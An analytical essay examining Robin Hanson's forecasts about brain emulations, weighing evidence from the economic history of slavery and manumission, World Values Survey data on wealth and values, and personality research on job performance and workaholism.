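In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea offers a theory of when owners use pain and when they use rewards. He distinguishes work that depends on effort, such as hauling ore, from work that depends on care, such as pruning a vine without harming it. Fear can make people work harder, but not more carefully. It also gives them a motive for sabotage, so the owner has to pay for supervision. Rewards cost the owner something too, but they encourage care and goodwill.

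A simple formula illustrates the idea. Suppose

output = effort^*a* × care^(1−*a*)

where *a* is the weight of effort in a particular job. Suppose also that threats raise effort by half and cut care by half, compared with ordinary rewards. If *a* is 0.9, as it might be for hauling ore, threats raise output by 34%. If *a* is 0.3, they lower it by 30%. With these numbers, threats raise output only where *a* is above about 0.63.

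Mining fits the theory well. At Potosí, the silver-mining centre in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it were all free. In the Chocó region of Colombia, slaves recovered precious metal from loose deposits, work that required more care than strength, and owners freed them at high rates. Ironworks in Maryland and Virginia relied more on incentive payments than on the whip, but mines in the same states did not.

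Farming also fits this pattern. Columella, a Roman writer on agriculture, advised against chain gangs and wanted an overseer who could manage people without cruelty. He even recommended sending slaves to the infirmary who were only pretending to be ill. Fenoaltea's figures may explain why a vineyard owner would be so lenient. A Roman slave could tend about five *iugera* of vines (roughly three acres), which cost around 10,000 sesterces to establish, five times the price of an ordinary slave. By contrast, the buildings, livestock and equipment that a careless or angry worker could damage on an American plantation were worth about $200 per slave, a quarter of an average slave's price.

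Manumission, the freeing of slaves, also varied greatly. American owners freed about 0.06% of their slaves each year in the 1850s. By one estimate from tax receipts, Roman owners freed at least 16,000 a year between 81 and 49 BC, out of three to four million slaves, which is seven to nine times the American rate. In many societies, from Han China to Latin America, owners freed slaves more often in cities, where more of the work had to be done carefully. The gap between Rome and the US South also had other causes, including southern laws that restricted manumission.

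Many owners freed people for payment. Cole describes manumission in Louisiana around 1800 as an economic transaction between slave and owner. The prospect of buying freedom gave people a reason to work well, even though the law usually treated their savings as the owner's property. Some owners acted out of generosity. John McDonogh, whose slaves made bricks and built houses in New Orleans, turned down $5,000 for a man he let buy his own freedom for $600. Caplan thinks sympathy explains most outright gifts of freedom, and cases like McDonogh's support him.

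However, Hanson's remark about slaves' productivity is too sweeping to cover plantations. Fenoaltea says that free labour could not compete with slave labour there, and Hanson himself thinks it plausible that plantation slaves produced more when threatened with pain. So the record supports Hanson for complex work and Caplan for simple, strenuous work. Hanson expects automation to leave ems with mostly complex jobs, so the evidence on vineyards and ironworks is more relevant to ems than the evidence on cotton fields.

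### Whether better information would change the pattern

Caplan accepts that artisans and city slaves were treated better than field hands, but he thinks this was because owners couldn't tell how much a skilled worker could produce. If he is right, copying emulations would remove the reason for better treatment, but if owners treated skilled slaves better because frightened people work carelessly, the reason would remain.

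Skilled jobs usually involve both problems, so the two are hard to separate. Slave auctions offer mixed evidence about information alone. St-Amour, Georges and Vencatachellum (2009), in *Asymmetric Information and Adverse Selection in Mauritian Slave Auctions*, found that prices were much higher when the buyer was related to the seller. They reason that relatives knew more about the person on sale, which suggests that ordinary bidders knew rather little. But Pritchett and Smith (2013) traced 568 people who were sold more than once in New Orleans and found that sellers' attempts to get rid of poor workers had relatively little effect on prices. Both studies concern what buyers knew on the day of sale, whereas an owner who had watched a carpenter for ten years knew far more and still often chose to reward him.

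Careful work is hard to compel partly because carelessness is hard to see. If the owner of a vineyard could see every bad cut as it happened, he could punish carelessness as easily as idleness. An em's owner could come closer to this by giving twenty copies the same contract to draft and comparing the results. The comparison would be less useful in research, where a copy may fail through bad luck or because the problem has no solution.

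Fear would still impair concentration, however well the owner measured the results. Fenoaltea cites psychological research suggesting that anger makes people more efficient at physical tasks but not at mental ones. An owner might try to remove the impairment by adjusting the worker's mood, but with that much control the owner could make the worker eager and would not need threats.

Threats of death might also stop working. Hanson expects competition to spread the attitude that the end of a spur is only forgetting. If he is right, a spur will not work harder to avoid deletion. Copies who care about each other might even hold back during Caplan's trial, accepting death so that the owner sets an easier target for the rest. Owners could still threaten pain, but they could also test it against ordinary rewards on separate sets of copies and keep whichever method was more profitable. The historical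 evidence suggests that rewards would usually be more profitable in demanding mental work.

### Whether owning an em would pay

Owning workers is profitable only if they produce more than they cost to keep. Fenoaltea, citing the economist Evsey Domar, notes that where labour is so abundant that an extra worker produces no more than subsistence, there is no point in owning people. Hanson expects em labour to be nearly this abundant. If a free lawyer costs 10 a day to run and accepts a wage of 10.1, an owner can gain at most 0.1 a day by enslaving her, and even light supervision would use that up. A reader made the same point in a comment under Hanson's review of the slavery literature.

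Enslaving ems would be much more profitable, and therefore more tempting, if few able people were willing to accept such low wages. Suppose the best lawyers available all insist on 30 a day, like lawyer C in the earlier example. Someone who enslaved C could gain up to 20 a day from each copy until the growing number of copies lowered the price of legal work.

Slavery would weaken selection for contentment with low pay and select instead for people who are cheap to control. C's copies, who lose their jobs in a free market to people content with less, could fill the profession under slavery while still believing that they deserved 30 a day, since nobody would ask what they wanted. A reader of a later post by Hanson objected that docile workers wouldn't win by asking for less money, because ems will have to accept the market rate or not exist. This objection is right about anyone who would rather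 take the market rate than not exist, but it doesn't address the cost of guarding people who resist.

### Making one person docile and copying the result

A slave breaker had to break people one at a time, but an em's owner could break a single lawyer, save the result and make a million copies. If the breaking took a year, that would be about half a minute per copy. Copying supports Caplan's argument more strongly than anything in the historical record, because it removes most of the expense that once limited the practice. However, every copy would also inherit whatever the breaking had done to the lawyer's judgement and initiative.

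Owners could avoid that damage by choosing someone who was already docile, but they would have fewer people to choose from. If an owner considered only the most docile 1% of ten billion people, and docility were unrelated to ability, the best person left for a task would be about 5.7 standard deviations above average instead of 6.4. Hanson's estimate of how far the best people outproduce the median implies that this would reduce output by roughly a tenth. Considering only the more docile half of humanity would reduce it by almost nothing. With 100,000 volunteers instead of ten billion people, insisting on the most docile 1% would reduce output by about a fifth.

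Owners seeking profit would therefore have good reason to avoid the most rebellious people, but they would choose extremely docile ones only for jobs where resistance was expensive and initiative added little value. Those are also the jobs that ordinary software could most easily take over.

Some owners might want obedience for its own sake. Hanson's *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* describes advice that slave owners in the US South wrote for each other in the mid-1800s. The owners enforced rules about when to sleep, whom to marry, what to eat and which church to attend, usually with beatings, although few of the rules had much to do with work, theft or escape. Hanson suspects that many owners were unconsciously displaying their dominance. If he is right, strong competition would push such owners out of business. But if competition were weak, humans who owned ems could fill the population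 with obedient ems and accept the lower output.

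## Historical and cross-national surveys: whether poverty would bring back farming-era values

Hanson expects ems to respect hierarchy more than people in rich countries do now, because ems would be poor. He expects poverty to have this effect whoever is copied, even if nobody chooses ems for obedience.

### From foragers to farmers and back

In Hanson's account, people before farming were foragers who lived in bands of roughly 20 to 50, shared big game, punished bragging and bullying, and spent a lot of time on music, dance and gossip. Farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, required behaviour that felt wrong to people with these habits. Farmers had to do long hours of tedious work, plan for next year, defend property and accept superiors. Hanson thinks farming societies got people to behave this way through stronger pressure to conform and religions whose gods cared about morals. He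 calls the resulting emphasis on duty, religion, hard work and conformity *farmer values*, and the older emphasis on leisure, tolerance and self-direction *forager values*.

Hanson thinks the pressure worked because people feared the threats behind it. As industry made people richer, they feared those threats less and drifted back towards what came naturally. Rich elites in and around farming-era cities had done the same earlier on a small scale, taking up forager-like habits in leisure, art and sex. Work is the main exception. He calls today's workers "hyper-farmers" who accept detailed orders and frequent public ranking that most farmers would have refused. They accept this treatment because refusing would threaten their incomes.

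Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime", a short period in which wealth protects people from the consequences of behaviour that evolution would normally remove. His best example is that richer people now have fewer children than poorer people, whereas in farming societies they tended to have more. He doesn't expect this period to last, because economic growth must eventually slow. A million years of growth at the last century's rate would multiply the economy by about 10 to the power of 3,000. Once growth slows, he expects population to catch up with resources and living standards to fall back to near subsistence, unless some government controls reproduction everywhere. Ems would reach near subsistence much sooner, because factories could make workers faster than the economy could grow.

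Hanson's forecast of em culture rests on two arguments. First, he expects ems to prefer industriousness to indulgence, plan for the long term, run their days by the clock and state rules explicitly, because the world has already moved in these directions during the industrial era and they seem to make a modern economy more productive. Second, he predicts that poverty will lead ems to value honour, order, hierarchy and religion more than people do now, and sharing, travel and variety less. The arguments sometimes conflict, as when Hanson expects ems to interpret social norms loosely because it is more productive, although poverty should make them more conformist. He makes no firm prediction about tolerance of inequality, or about whether ems will identify more as individuals or as members of groups.

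Low income alone can't produce farmer values, because foragers were poor too. Hanson says that incomes were near subsistence in both eras and that farmers had more material comforts than foragers. People must also live in a way that requires them to act against their inclinations. Hanson thinks em life would qualify, but the more employers choose to copy people who love working, the less those people will need religion or conformity to keep them working.

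Hanson makes an exception for sex. Ems don't need sex to reproduce, so he expects their attitudes to it to stay forager-like however poor they are. The same reasoning should apply to other farming norms that would lose their purpose, such as strict discipline of children, since em children would be rare.

### Values in rich and poor countries

The main evidence that values vary with wealth comes from the World Values Survey, which has polled representative samples in more than a hundred countries since 1981. According to Hanson, two dimensions account for about 70% of the variation in values between nations. One runs from poor countries to rich ones. People in poor countries put more weight on religion, marriage, patriotism, hard work and trust in authority, while people in rich countries put more on self-direction, tolerance, leisure and trust in other people. Much the same dimension separates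 conservatives from liberals within a country.

The other dimension, independent of the first, runs from "small family" values, common in the United States, to "community" values, common in Russia. Small-family values stress achievement and dominance, while community values stress humility and care for others. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz found two similar contrasts in the values of individuals: security, conformity and tradition versus openness to change, and self-advancement versus concern for others.

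Poverty therefore lets us predict only one of the two dimensions. Community values are more common where people grow rice, where farming began early and where there is more disease. Most theories about these links also imply stronger community values in crowded places, and em cities would be extremely crowded. But ems wouldn't grow rice or catch infections, so it is hard to say whether crowding alone would have the same effect.

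Later survey waves complicate the link with wealth. Hanson's April 2024 post *World Value Drift* discusses an analysis of 40 questions that the survey asked 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries with similar incomes still tended to have similar values, and no other factor predicted similarity as well. But although most countries grew richer over those four decades, their values moved apart. National averages diverged on 27 of the 40 questions, most of all on questions about individual freedom. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on the importance of obedience in children.

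Canada and Hong Kong responded very differently to the same growth in income per person, from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020.

| Place | Survey question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Hong Kong | Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Canada | Responsibility is important in a child | 53% | 47% |
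| Hong Kong | Responsibility is important in a child | 19% | 52% |
| Australia | Obedience is important in a child | 39% | 18% |
| Pakistan | Obedience is important in a child | 32% | 49% |

Canada and Hong Kong both became more tolerant of homosexuality, as Hanson's theory predicts, but the gap between them widened by half. Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience. Neighbouring countries grew more alike. The link between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh, and countries with similar religions also had similar values. If region and religion matter this much among humans, the values of poor ems would depend a good deal on where their originals grew up.

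Changes in wording may account for some of these trends. The University of Michigan's *Inglehart cited in story on perceived translational issues in World Values Survey* summarises a press article that attributed some apparent shifts in particular countries partly to translators changing the questions between waves. This could distort a single country's figures quite badly, but it is unlikely to have produced the same pattern across dozens of countries.

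Everyday manners have changed more uniformly than attitudes to sex and family. Eriksson reports in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* that norms across 90 societies generally loosened over twenty years, but people became less tolerant of the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. So not all kinds of tolerance rise with income, and there is no reason to expect them all to fall together among ems.

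### Whether income causes the difference

Hanson thinks the values of rich countries are more a result of wealth than a cause of it. An analysis of values surveys in 109 countries supports the opposite order, because it found that the spread of values such as respect for individual rights predicts later economic development and democracy. Both could be true, since wealth might encourage tolerance and tolerance might then help trade. But if values mostly come first, taking away people's wealth would not change their values much.

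The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who directed the World Values Survey, made the best-known argument that wealth changes values rather than the reverse. He thought that people prioritize whatever is scarce, and that their priorities mostly reflect the conditions they grew up in. He drew on surveys of six West European countries from about 1970. Among people aged 65 or over, those who put economic and physical security first outnumbered those who put self-expression first by twelve to one. Among people born after the Second World War, slightly more put self-expression first. Both groups lived in the same prosperous countries, but the older people had grown up in harder times.

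Inglehart's theory supports Hanson on the effect of poverty but casts doubt on his forecast about ems. Among humans, values change mainly because younger generations replace older ones, and copying an adult doesn't create a younger generation. An em whose original grew up in a comfortable suburb would remember that childhood, and so would each of its million copies. By Inglehart's reasoning, they could earn subsistence wages for a century without losing the outlook that childhood gave them. The few children raised in the em world might grow up with different values. They could eventually matter more than their number suggests, because Hanson expects a few of them to be copied into a great many workers.

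Some evidence suggests that values can move backwards when incomes fall. Inglehart found that Russians shifted towards values of survival and security after the Soviet economy collapsed in the 1990s. This is probably the closest historical parallel to what Hanson predicts, because many of them had grown up in better conditions. But they also lived through a steep rise in early deaths and the end of their political system, so we cannot tell how much of the change was due to income alone.

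Social organisation may also shape values. The historian Ian Morris has a theory close to Hanson's, in which values depend on how much energy a society captures from its surroundings. Great Transition Initiative's *Fueling Value Change* objects that the effect of energy on values depends on how people organise themselves, citing maritime city-states in the farming age. This objection applies strongly to ems, who would have incomes like those of medieval peasants but would live in cities, work in offices for very large firms, and inherit no farmland.

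Hanson (2026) tested his theory in *Staying Like Foragers*. He asked three language models to find 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to score each change as a move towards forager ways, towards farmer ways, or neither. Of the changes they could classify in the past century, 89% were towards forager ways. The share was 59% and 65% in the two centuries before that, and 37% from 1400 to 1726.

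The reversal after 1726 fits the theory, since sustained growth in incomes came later. However, the same models both chose the changes and scored them, and divorce reform and women's rights are easy examples for a model to produce when listing notable events of the past century. The middle figures also fit the theory less well than the last one. Incomes in the West rose several-fold between 1826 and 1926, so if wealth were the main cause, the tendency towards forager ways should already have been strong by 1926. Hanson also attributes recent trends to better connections between people, which lead them to treat the whole world as their band, and to schools, which have brought young people together in youth cultures that change values quickly.

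In another post, *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, Hanson gave wealth a smaller role. He listed 16 possible causes of modern changes in values, asked people in online polls which mattered most, and scaled their answers from 0 to 100. Doubt about the supernatural beliefs behind traditional norms came first with 100, followed by growing confidence in reasoning about values with 85. The cause closest to Hanson's forager theory, that traditional norms conflicted with natural human feelings, scored 0. Hanson says he would rather have polled historians, and six language models gave very different rankings. Still, he drew an account from the scores in which traditional authorities first lost status to reasoners and innovators, then other societies copied the ones that seemed to be winning, and third, values drifted slowly from farmer to forager.

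This order matters for ems, because poverty could remove the third cause without affecting the first. If people gave up a religion because they stopped believing its account of the world, a fall in pay gives them no new reason to believe it. Ems would also remember what their originals knew about geology and evolution. Hanson's forecast that poor ems will be more religious therefore looks weaker than his forecast that they will work hard.

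### The English wills

Farming societies may also have acquired their values without social pressure. The economic historian Gregory Clark, whose work Hanson uses for his claim about farmers' birth rates, argued in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that centuries of economic competition had changed who was born. His main evidence was English wills, mostly from Suffolk and Essex in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. A will shows roughly how much a man owned and which of his children were still alive. The richest men left about four surviving children on average, and the poorest about two.

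If one man in ten is rich and leaves four children while everyone else leaves two, rich men's children will make up about 18% of the next generation. England did not have enough large farms and profitable workshops for all the children of the rich, so many ended up lower in society than their parents. Clark inferred that they brought with them the habits that had made their families rich, such as thrift, patience and hard work, which they had learned or inherited from their parents. He saw a sign of this in the fall of English interest rates from about 10% in the Middle Ages to 4% or 5% in the eighteenth century, as one would expect if people had become more patient.

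The wills record property and children, but not thrift. A rich man's son might have done well because he inherited land, and lenders might have charged less because courts had become more reliable. The economist Deirdre McCloskey also objected that the resemblance between ancestors and descendants fades quickly. If each generation keeps half of its parents' advantage, great-great-grandchildren keep about 6% of it. In later work on rare surnames, Clark found that social status persists much more strongly, with around three-quarters passed on each generation, which would leave about 32%. But families can pass on status through money and connections as well as through character.

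David de la Croix, Eric Schneider and Jacob Weisdorf (2019) later found that the English middle classes reproduced fastest once people who never married or had no children were counted. The elite were more often single or childless, so overall they reproduced no faster than the lower classes. This weakens the claim that the very richest spread their values, though Clark could reply that craftsmen and traders were at least as likely to be thrifty.

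An industrious population can also have causes other than selection. Voth's *Culture and the Great Escape* describes two competing accounts of the cultural origins of the Industrial Revolution. One emphasizes useful knowledge and the growing respectability of commerce, and the other emphasizes coercion, including factory discipline, clock-time and mass schooling. If discipline taught people to keep regular hours, English industriousness is evidence for Hanson's view that societies can push people into unnatural habits. If Clark is right that some of those habits spread because families without them died out, a sudden return to poverty would not recreate them.

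Clark's evidence is more useful for the forecast that competition will select hard-working people. McCloskey's objection does not apply to copying, because each copy keeps all of its parent's advantage.

### Poor people in comfortable surroundings

Hanson's ems would have subsistence incomes without hunger, cold, illness or dirt, and most would remember a good deal of recent leisure. Every poor population in the surveys, and every one in the history of farming, has faced at least some of these hardships. Nobody has observed people with very little income living in beautiful places without pain.

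Hanson thinks farmers conformed out of fear, so on his theory the hardships should matter more than the low income. Ems have less to fear than farmers did, because slow retirement is cheap and competition favours ems who don't much mind ending. They might be less frightened than any poor population before them, in which case poverty might not make them conform.

Low income would still limit what ems could do. An em who earns 10 a day and costs 10 a day to run can't take a month off, whatever its values. Someone studying its behaviour might conclude that it valued work over leisure, when it couldn't afford leisure. If wages rose, an em with farmer values would keep working, while one with suppressed forager values would stop. Hanson's evidence about industrial workers suggests that many people would stop, since they accept discipline at work and relax it everywhere else.

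A stable environment might make ems more traditional even without fear. The economist Nathan Nunn argues that following tradition can be an effective way to make decisions, but that inherited traits change slowly and may stop being useful when the world changes. To fast ems, the world would change slowly. Even if the economy doubled every month, each doubling would take about 83 subjective years, compared with about 15 years today. What an em learned in its youth would stay useful for most of its career, and so would the advice of older copies. Stability is therefore a better reason than poverty to expect respect for elders and custom, but it gives no particular reason to expect religion or honour.

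### Cultural drift

Since 2024 Hanson has written mostly about a different process, which he calls cultural drift. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a talk in which he compares cultures to species. He thinks evolution between cultures matters more than evolution within them, as it does for species. A firm can try a new machine while its neighbours keep the old one, but it is hard for one person to adopt new norms about marriage or status while everyone around them keeps the old ones. Such norms improve mainly when whole societies with bad ones shrink or disappear. There are now far fewer separate cultures than a few centuries ago, and less famine and war to eliminate any of them, so although norms still change, very little pushes them in a useful direction.

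This makes the dreamtime look more dangerous than it did in his book, where it was a pleasant exception that would end as the world returned to competition. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson thinks it likely that the present civilisation will fall and that much less forager-like ones will replace it, perhaps founded by descendants of two of today's religious groups, the Amish and the Haredim. His first worry is falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the population and eventually stop innovation. In October 2026, Hanson wrote in *Overcoming Bias* that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

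Emulations might arrive in time to prevent this. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a July 2024 post, Hanson considers whether their cultures would drift too. He expects selection to become much stronger, because wages would fall to subsistence and digital minds could then succumb to "poverty, disease, and war" as easily as people did several centuries ago. A reader asked whether a virtual world could easily prevent these, especially disease. It could prevent disease, but selection between cultures doesn't require anyone to fall ill. An em city whose norms waste a tenth of its hardware will grow more slowly than its rivals, however comfortable its inhabitants are.

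This argument is stronger than the one from fear, but it gives less support to farmer values in particular. Competition between em cities would favour whichever norms made em cities grow. Some farming norms, such as saving and keeping promises, might do that, but others might have been useful only in villages. Selection between cultures also requires several cultures, and Hanson is unsure whether ems would have them. Cheap communication and dense cities would push ems towards a single culture, but different groups might handle the change from biological humans differently and so grow apart. If there were only one culture, the values of even very poor ems could keep drifting.

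Hanson became somewhat more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*. He thinks most people oppose giving capitalism more control over human life but might accept it among AIs or ems, where it could shape culture strongly enough to stop the drift. One reader objected that he was mixing up several meanings of "adaptive", because capitalism makes companies richer while leaving their employees with fewer children. This objection is serious for humans, who give up family time to earn more, but the conflict would mostly disappear for ems, since a clan that earns more can buy hardware for more copies.

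The outcome also depends on how humans treat ems. Hanson thinks drift could continue if humans loved ems enough to protect them from competition, or feared them enough to force them to keep to human culture. In the second case, ems could be as poor as medieval peasants and still be unable to develop their own norms, because their official values would change whenever human values did.

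## Studies of productive people: their traits, work habits and moral preferences

Hanson bases the parts of his forecast that depend on selection, rather than on poverty or culture, on research about workers alive today. He expects ems to be conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, honest and calm because he finds that productive people tend to be. Psychologists have measured most of these links many times, and their results mostly match the direction he claims. But the links are weak, and the evidence that workaholics perform better is even weaker.

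### Personality, intelligence and job performance

Most of this research uses the Big Five, which describes personality by five broad traits. Conscientious people are organised, persistent and self-controlled. Agreeable people are cooperative and trusting, extraverts are sociable and assertive, and neurotic people are prone to anxiety and low moods. People high in openness are curious and imaginative. Researchers usually score workers with a questionnaire and compare the scores with job performance, which most workplaces measure by a supervisor's rating.

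*Big five personality traits and performance* (Zell and Lesick, 2022) combined 54 meta-analyses covering more than 550,000 people. Conscientiousness correlated most strongly with overall performance, at .19, where 0 would be no prediction and 1 perfect prediction. The correlations for the other four traits were .10 to .13 in size, and the one for neuroticism was negative. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett and colleagues, 2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 workers, and estimated a correlation of .22 between intelligence and job performance.

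The last column of the table converts each correlation into odds, assuming that traits and performance follow bell curves. If a trait had no link with performance, the figure would be 50%.

| Trait | Performance measured | Correlation | Chance that someone in the better half on this trait performs above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Jobs | .22 | 57% |
| Conscientiousness | Jobs | .20 | 56% |
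| Neuroticism | Jobs | −.15 | 55% (calmer half) |
| Extraversion | Jobs | .14 | 54% |
| Openness | All kinds | .13 | 54% |
| Agreeableness | All kinds | .10 | 53% |

So the traits on Hanson's list correlate with job performance in the directions he says, but agreeableness by itself barely predicts how well someone will work. Weak correlations could still matter, because employers of ems would select far more strongly than any personnel manager does.

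Some of these traits matter mainly at work. Extraversion had no link with academic performance (−.01) and neuroticism almost none (−.03), while conscientiousness mattered more for academic performance (.28) than for job performance. Em firms that picked people by exam results would therefore get diligent people who were no more sociable or calm than average.

The figure for conscientiousness may be too high. Kepes and McDaniel (2015), in *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, reanalysed the largest collection of data on the subject and found that journals had tended to leave out small effects, which inflated the correlation by about 30%. If the same is true of the .20 in the table, the real figure is about .14. But Wilmot, Wiernik and Ones, in *Mapping Domains of Life Success*, checked 111 meta-analyses of personality and success in life,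 and all 42 that had tested for this kind of bias reported little or none. Many of those 42 concerned outcomes other than job performance, so both findings can be right.

Psychologists disagree more sharply about intelligence. For decades the standard estimate of its correlation with job performance was .51, from a 1998 review, and in 2022 Sackett's group reduced it to .31 by correcting older data differently. Much of the dispute concerns *range restriction*. Researchers can measure job performance only among people who were hired, and these people vary less in intelligence than the applicants did, because employers tend to reject applicants who seem less able. If the true correlation among applicants is .5, and those hired vary only half as much in intelligence, the correlation among those hired will be only about .28. Sackett's group thinks earlier researchers overcorrected for this. Ones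 and Viswesvaran defend the corrections and the higher estimates in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. The dispute was still going in September 2025, when they joined Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) in writing *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

The higher estimates are more relevant to selecting ems than to hiring at an ordinary firm, because employers would choose from everyone willing to be scanned, not just people who already hold the job, and so would face the full range of ability. If intelligence matters much more than temperament across that range, the people selected would differ from others mainly in intelligence, and their values would depend on what intelligent people tend to care about.

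None of these correlations shows that personality causes good work. Zell and Lesick point out that success might change personality, or that something else, such as family background, might explain both (reported in PsyPost, *Synthesis of over 50 meta-analyses examines link between big five personality*, 2022). This matters less for copying than for most uses of the research. If a successful career made a lawyer conscientious, her copies will be conscientious too. The cause matters only if an employer wants to alter someone. Making a careless lawyer more careful would raise her output only if carefulness helps make other lawyers good.

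### Complex jobs and extreme scores

Wilmot and Ones (2019), in *A century of research on conscientiousness at work*, drew on 92 meta-analyses with over 1.1 million participants and found that conscientiousness had a desirable link with 98% of 175 outcomes, from training to leadership. But its effect on performance was weaker in highly complex occupations. According to the University of Minnesota's summary of the research, conscientiousness helps most when people pursue conventional goals through persistence, in predictable surroundings.

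Hanson expects automation to leave ems with mostly complex jobs. *Criterion validity of the 10 personality aspects for performance in South Africa* cites research by Wilmot and Ones which found that openness predicts performance in professional work better (.20) than conscientiousness does (.14). Open people tend to like novelty, art and unconventional ideas. These tastes are closer to forager values than to the duty and conformity that Hanson expects of ems. Selection for professional skill might therefore work against the effects he attributes to poverty.

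The South African researchers divided each of the Big Five into two narrower aspects, splitting openness, for example, into intellect (an interest in ideas) and an aesthetic side. In their sample of about 200 people, the best predictors of good work were intellect and industriousness, the hard-working side of conscientiousness. Employers choosing on this evidence would keep people's curiosity about problems but have no particular reason to keep their love of music.

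Their results on misconduct also bear on docility, though the sample is small. Industrious people did fewer things that harmed their employer (a correlation of −.22), and so did assertive people (−.14). Politeness, the side of agreeableness that includes deference to others, was almost unrelated to such behavior (−.03).

Nobody knows whether the most conscientious people are the best workers. Most studies assume that each extra point of conscientiousness adds the same amount to performance. In-Sue Oh and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,190 employees of a pharmaceutical company, using machine-learning methods that can fit curves. Temple University's summary, *Revisiting the Nature and Strength of the Personality Job Performance Relations*, reports that conscientiousness was again the strongest predictor of performance, but that extremely high levels brought no further gain. Agreeableness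 also had a slightly curved relationship with performance. The curved models were only slightly more accurate than straight lines, and few people in any company have extreme scores, so the exact relationship at the highest scores is uncertain. If the gains do level off, employers would want clearly conscientious people but would gain nothing by insisting on the most conscientious person.

Alnafisah (2026) argues that much of the evidence on personality comes from stable, predictable jobs that differ from much of today's work. Em jobs might be unusually stable, because fast ems would see little change in the wider economy during a career, and this would favour conscientiousness. But they might instead be unusually changeable if software takes over routine tasks and leaves ems only the less predictable ones.

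Honesty has better support than most of Hanson's list. *Personality and job performance* (Pletzer and Abrahams, 2025) reviews research on the Big Five, the HEXACO traits, and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. HEXACO revises the Big Five and adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed. The HEXACO traits explained more of the differences in job performance than either of the other sets. Personality predicted misconduct such as theft best, voluntary help to colleagues less well, and how well people did their main tasks least well.

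An employer of ems would care about misconduct even more than employers do now, because copying one dishonest clerk could give it a million thieves. It could also test for dishonesty much more thoroughly before copying anyone. Hanson's prediction that ems would be honest is therefore more plausible than the correlations alone suggest, at least for honesty towards employers. People who are honest with their employer can still deceive customers or rivals on its behalf.

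### Why pay is a poor guide

Researchers often study high earners as a proxy for very productive people, because pay is easy to compare across occupations. Some results hold for both groups. *Who does well in life?* found that, in a representative sample of 9,646 American adults, conscientious people tended to have higher incomes, more wealth and greater life satisfaction. The links were small to medium in size, even after controlling for intelligence and the other four Big Five traits.

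Agreeable people tend to perform slightly better at work but earn less. Timothy Judge, Beth Livingston and Charlice Hurst (2012), in *Do Nice Guys—and Gals—Really Finish Last?*, compared agreeableness with earnings in several American surveys. Disagreeable men earned about 18% more than agreeable men, and disagreeable women about 5% more than agreeable women.

Bargaining could explain the contradiction. Suppose two lawyers each bring their firm 130 a day. One threatens to leave unless she gets 110, while the other dislikes conflict and accepts 90. A researcher who measures success by pay will conclude that the first lawyer is more productive. But the firm makes 20 a day from her and 40 from her colleague, so if it could copy one of them, it would copy the colleague. Em employers would compare workers by the lowest pay they would accept for a unit of work, so reluctance to haggle would be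 an advantage.

Besides any difference in bargaining, agreeable people may also earn less because they choose worse-paid jobs such as nursing or teaching, or turn down promotions that would take them away from their families. Supervisors may give them good ratings partly because they are pleasant to manage, so their output may be no better than anyone else's. An em employer could check this by giving copies of several candidates the same work and counting what they produce.

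The low pay of agreeable people is a reason to expect agreeable rather than disagreeable ems. Hanson's prediction that ems would be agreeable rests on such workers' slightly better performance, and it would be safer if it also rested on their low pay. The main exception would be jobs in which ems bargain for someone else. A firm would want its negotiators to be tough with customers but undemanding towards the firm, and perhaps few people today have both qualities.

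### Devotion to work

Hanson also expects ems to be workaholics. Psychologists have used this word in conflicting ways, as Taris and de Jonge show in *Workaholism* (2024), a review of fifty years of research. Some researchers see workaholics as addicts and others as happy high achievers. Some define workaholism only by hours worked, while others also require an inner drive. Taris and de Jonge use the word for people who feel driven to work, often by internal pressure, and who put in far more effort than anyone could reasonably expect.

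In *All Work and No Play?* (2016), the best-known analysis of workaholism, Clark, Michel and colleagues found that it was associated with perfectionism and with a competitive, impatient "Type A" personality, but was generally unrelated to conscientiousness. Across 12 samples totalling 6,726 people, workaholism had no significant link with overall job performance. According to Taris and de Jonge, Clark and colleagues also found that workaholics had slightly better career prospects, but were somewhat more likely to behave in ways that harmed their employers.

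Most later studies in the review found that workaholics performed the same as or worse than other people. Norwegian nurses with high workaholism scores were more likely to doze off at work, or to harm themselves or others there. Taris and de Jonge call the idea that workaholics perform better "clearly discredited".

When more recent samples are added, the correlation between workaholism and performance rises to about .14. Nearly all of this comes from activities outside a person's main job, such as helping colleagues. People who work excessively do more of these activities (a correlation of .28) but are hardly any better at their main tasks (.03). The result also depends heavily on the questionnaire. The correlation between working excessively and performance is −.07 in studies that use the Dutch Workaholism Scale and .33 in those that use the Work Addiction Risk Test.

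Researchers are still trying to agree on a measure of workaholism. In March 2026, *What is the core of workaholism?* proposed a 15-item scale built from the existing ones. Its three parts are overinvestment in work, overdependence on it, and tension between work and the rest of life. Em employers would be eager to copy someone who works 70 hours a week, enjoys it and has no family to neglect, but that person would score low on the third part and might not count as a workaholic.

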